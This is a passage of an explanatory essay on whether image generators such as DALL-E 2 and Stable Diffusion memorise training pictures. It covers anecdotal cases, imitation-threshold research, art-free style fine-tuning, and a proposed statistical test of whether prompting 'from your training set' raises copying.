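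Others in the discussion were sceptical. One suspected that the system had put a cabin where a cabin should be, and asked to see the pictures. Gwern wondered what training image could have taught the system this. A wide view of the shore would have had the wrong shape, and the core of DALL-E 2 was trained on very small pictures, with separate networks adding most of the pixels afterwards. He thought it more likely that cabin architecture is fairly stereotypical and that the system had got it right by chance.

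Luck is more plausible than it may seem. By Gwern's account, DALL-E 2 had already produced millions of pictures. If one in 100,000 resembled a building that its user knew, three million pictures would have included about 30 such matches, and those are the ones people would post about. Neighbouring cabins also tend to look alike, so a variation on one may well resemble another nearby.

Gwern proposed several checks:

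- Search Google and Yandex for a photograph that shows both cabins.
- Use the nearest street addresses as prompts, since a caption would probably contain an address if it identified the place at all.
- Start from a photograph instead of a watercolour.
- Have the system extend a photograph of one cabin sideways, and see whether the other appears in the right place.

The address plays the same role as the name alone in the photographer's test. Extending the photograph is the most demanding check, because the system would have to get the building's position and surroundings right as well as the building itself. It still needs a baseline, because a generator might often add a second cabin to a lakeside scene. Extending photographs of cabins on other lakes would provide one. Judges who don't know which lake is which could then try to match the added buildings to photographs of the real neighbours.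 The cabin's owner does not seem to have posted the pictures or run any of these checks.

In the other case, which is harder to dismiss, a reader asked for big black furry monsters in construction outfits, dripping with seaweed and using a dolly to pick up a dumpster in an alley. Two of the pictures instead showed a realistic young woman, with the same hairstyle and clothes in both. When someone else ran the prompt again, one picture in ten showed approximately the same woman. One participant suspected she was a real person and searched for her face on Google Images and Yandex. The Yandex search returned many women who looked like her, but nothing that explained why she appeared in response to this prompt.

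Another participant noticed that both of the original pictures had a white house wall on the left, the same lighting and the same shirt. This points towards a stored photograph, because a model that had only learned a woman's face would be more likely to vary her clothes and surroundings. The participant suggested that the model had produced a fashion picture in response to the combination of words such as "wearing", "outfits", "black" and "photo". This is plausible because Somepalli and colleagues had found that a model prompted with one image's caption could produce copies of other images.

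But nobody found an original, so the picture was never shown to be a copy. The woman could also be a default image that the model produces without having copied it. The failed searches don't rule out a stored photograph, since search engines don't cover everything in a private training set. A tester could have removed "outfits", "alley" and "dolly" from the prompt one at a time to see when the woman disappeared. A tester could also have tried "a photo of a woman wearing a black outfit in an alley". If that prompt had produced many different women, the monster prompt's connection with this one would have looked more like memorisation.

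### How many pictures a concept needs

A model that can draw a recognisable person has usually trained on many pictures of that person. Verma and colleagues tried to estimate how many it takes. They call drawing a recognisable person or style *imitation*, as distinct from copying one training image. The *imitation threshold* is the smallest number of training pictures a model needs to do this.

The direct way to find the threshold would be to train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of one person. The researchers estimated that even an efficient search would cost about $10 million, so they instead took finished models and compared people and artists who appear in the training data with different frequencies. They used four sets of 400: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists.

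To count the training pictures of each person or style, they searched the captions for the name. Only about 60% of the pictures they found showed that person or style, so they used a classifier to remove the others. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name, using five prompts with 200 seeds each, and scored their similarity to the ten most similar training pictures. Finally, they sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a statistical method to find the first point where the average score jumped.

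| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model trained on LAION-400M | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Celebrities may need more pictures than politicians because they more often share a picture with other people. The 2024 version found that, among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians appeared alone in about twice as many pictures as celebrities did. Cacee Cobb, for instance, appears in 706 training pictures but is alone in only 6, and the model drew her poorly.

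The results are less precise than they look. Verma and colleagues give margins of only 1 to 5 pictures for the figures in the table, but these apply to the average of 1,000 calculations on random subsets of names. For celebrities on Stable Diffusion 1.1, they also give the threshold as 399 ± 85, which is a better guide to its uncertainty. The scoring method matters too. For classical artists on the same model, the threshold was 112 in the 2024 version and 304 in the final version. Among other changes between the two, the researchers compared generated pictures with the ten most similar training pictures instead of all of them.

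The method also assumes that people with different numbers of pictures are otherwise comparable, and that every picture contributes equally. Verma and colleagues report that tests supported these assumptions. They also trained models on new concepts with various numbers of pictures and found thresholds within 10% of their estimates. But they stress that each threshold applies to a whole domain, such as artistic styles, so a threshold of 304 does not mean that a model needs 304 paintings by Van Gogh.

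Verma and colleagues suggest that a model can't reproduce a person or style that appears less often than the threshold. This is too strong if "reproduce" includes copying. One photograph repeated on 200 web pages can lead to a near copy, even if the model never learns to draw the person in any other pose. A simple count of pictures doesn't distinguish this case from 200 different photographs of the person, from which the model would be more likely to learn the face.

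### Learning a style without a history of art

Far fewer pictures are enough if someone trains a finished model specifically on one style. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, tested this on a model that had seen almost no art. From a large collection of photographs, they removed those whose captions mentioned art, then used CLIP to remove others that looked like art, which left 9.11 million pictures. They trained the autoencoder and image network from scratch, and used a text encoder that had learned only from text, so that it could not supply any knowledge of how paintings look.

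After filtering, about 70 pictures in a sample of 10,000 still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but none contained a painting. By the rule used for copies above, fewer than about 0.03% of all the pictures probably contain one, so the whole collection could still include up to 2,700 paintings. The researchers estimate that about a third of the pictures in a LAION subset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain artwork.

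Ren and colleagues then trained small LoRA add-ons for 17 artists, using between 9 and 50 paintings for each. They added "in the style of V* art" to the captions, where V* is a made-up token, to link the phrase to the artist's style. A second loss term kept the model's predictions nearly unchanged when the phrase was missing, so that the model would not turn every picture into a painting.

In a user study, people saw three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures matched the style better. When the alternative was Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the artist's name in the prompt, 76.2% preferred the adapted model. People chose the adapted model only 31.5% of the time when the alternative was StyleAligned, a method that transfers the style of a reference picture, running on Stable Diffusion 1.4. StyleAligned's style score fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when it ran on the art-free model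 instead, so earlier training on art helps some methods.

The few dozen paintings here are consistent with the several hundred pictures in Verma and colleagues' results, because fine-tuning shows the model the same few paintings repeatedly, always with the same phrase, whereas in ordinary training they are mixed with hundreds of millions of unrelated pictures. Gwern gives another example of how little art a network may need. A network trained to classify photographs can help repaint a picture in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, although it may never have trained on a painting. But that method needs *Starry Night* itself as an input.

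### What a recognisable style shows about one picture

A recognisable style in a model's output is reasonable evidence that the model trained on some of the artist's work, or on imitations of it. Early users of DALL-E 2 noticed that "a painting by" an artist often gave different results from "in the style of" the artist, and some suspected that the second phrase led the model to draw on pictures by imitators.

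The evidence is much weaker for any one picture. Suppose an illustrator has published 2,000 drawings and a model learned her style from 300 of them. If nothing is known about which ones, any given drawing has a 15% chance of being among the 300. Seeing the style in a generated picture does not raise that chance noticeably, because the model would have learned nearly the same style without that drawing. In Bayes' rule, the important quantity is

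$$\frac{P(\text{recognisable style}\mid\text{drawing used})}{P(\text{recognisable style}\mid\text{drawing not used})}$$

which is close to 1 when the model has hundreds of other drawings to learn from. It could be much higher for an artist with only ten drawings online, but at that number ordinary training would probably not produce a recognisable style at all.

It is also hard to trace a styled picture back to the images that influenced it. Ren and colleagues used a method that estimates which training images contributed most to an output. For a picture in Picasso's style, the top five were all Picasso examples, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were ordinary photographs.

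A model's failure to imitate an artist's style is no better as evidence that her work was absent from the training data. If a developer trained on all 50 drawings by a little-known illustrator, the model would probably still fail to imitate her, since 50 is well below every threshold in Verma and colleagues' table. To show that her drawings were used, she would have to rely on a near copy of one of them or on the statistical tests.

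### Testing "from your training set"

The same method can show whether the phrase "from your training set" has any effect beyond the one its words would have in a caption. A tester could write short prompts on many subjects, such as "a photograph of a lighthouse", and run each with several endings, using the same seeds.

| Ending | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "from your training set" | The wording under test |
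| "from your picture set" | A neutral phrase of the same length and form |
| "from your test set" | Similar technical language, but for pictures that developers usually keep out of training |
| "from a stock website" | Language that may bring up widely duplicated pictures without mentioning training |

The main comparison is with the neutral phrase. It should come at the same place in the prompt as the phrase being tested, and the text encoder should split it into the same number of tokens. Length matters because the effect of a phrase depends partly on how much other text is in the prompt. In Su and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion XL, adding one artist's name to a simple prompt gave pictures with an average similarity of 0.571 to those made without a name. Adding a second name changed the pictures less (similarity 0.711), and adding a third changed them less again (0.782).

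The tester would search the training data for near copies of each output, so the test only works on a model whose training data is public. It may also take many pictures. If one picture in 3,000 is a near copy with the neutral phrase, the tester would need about 70,000 pictures per ending for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Somepalli and colleagues used a looser measure and found strong resemblance in 1.88% of pictures. At that rate, about 1,200 pictures per ending would be enough, but many of the matches would not be copies.

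Captions that already produce copies on some seeds would make the test more sensitive. With these captions, comparing the caption plus "from your training set" with the caption alone would be misleading, because any extra words can disturb the wording that triggers a copy. Suppose, in another invented example, that a caption gives 31 copies in 50 by itself and 12 in 50 with either "from your training set" or the neutral phrase added. Without testing the neutral phrase, the tester would wrongly conclude that mentioning the training set suppresses copying, when adding other words has the same effect.

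The result should be an average over captions:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{\text{training}}-r_i^{\text{neutral}}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the copying rate for caption $i$ with each ending and $n$ is the number of captions. Fifty seeds of one caption show only what the phrase does to that caption. If the difference typically varied by 20 percentage points from one caption to another, 200 captions would give about an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of 4 points. The public list for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has more than 300 prompts labelled as giving exact or template copies. The tester should leave out those that produce a copy on nearly every seed, since their rates have no room to rise.

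If prompts that mention a training set produced more copies of training images than baseline prompts did, that would not be enough to show that the model represents which images were in its training data. Articles about machine learning often reprint the same grids of sample pictures, and a model could have memorised one with "training set" in its caption. Prompting with that phrase would then reproduce the image in the same way as prompting with any other memorised caption. The tester therefore has to exclude matches whose captions mention training sets, and check which pictures the remaining copies reproduce.

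| Result with "from your training set" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More grids, diagrams or sports equipment, but no more copies | The words have their usual caption meaning |
| More copies, nearly all of a few pictures | Those pictures are linked to the phrase |
| More copies, but "from a stock website" raises the rate equally | The phrase favours common, duplicated pictures |
| More copies of many unrelated pictures than with any other ending | The model may be responding to the request for training images |

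Only the last result would support a membership report, and only if it held up with new captions and seeds. A more recognisable subject without more copies would not count, because that reflects concept knowledge.

On a chatbot, the tester would also have to check the revised prompts. If the language model replaced "from your training set" with a description of a famous photograph, the copying rate could rise even though the image model never received the phrase.
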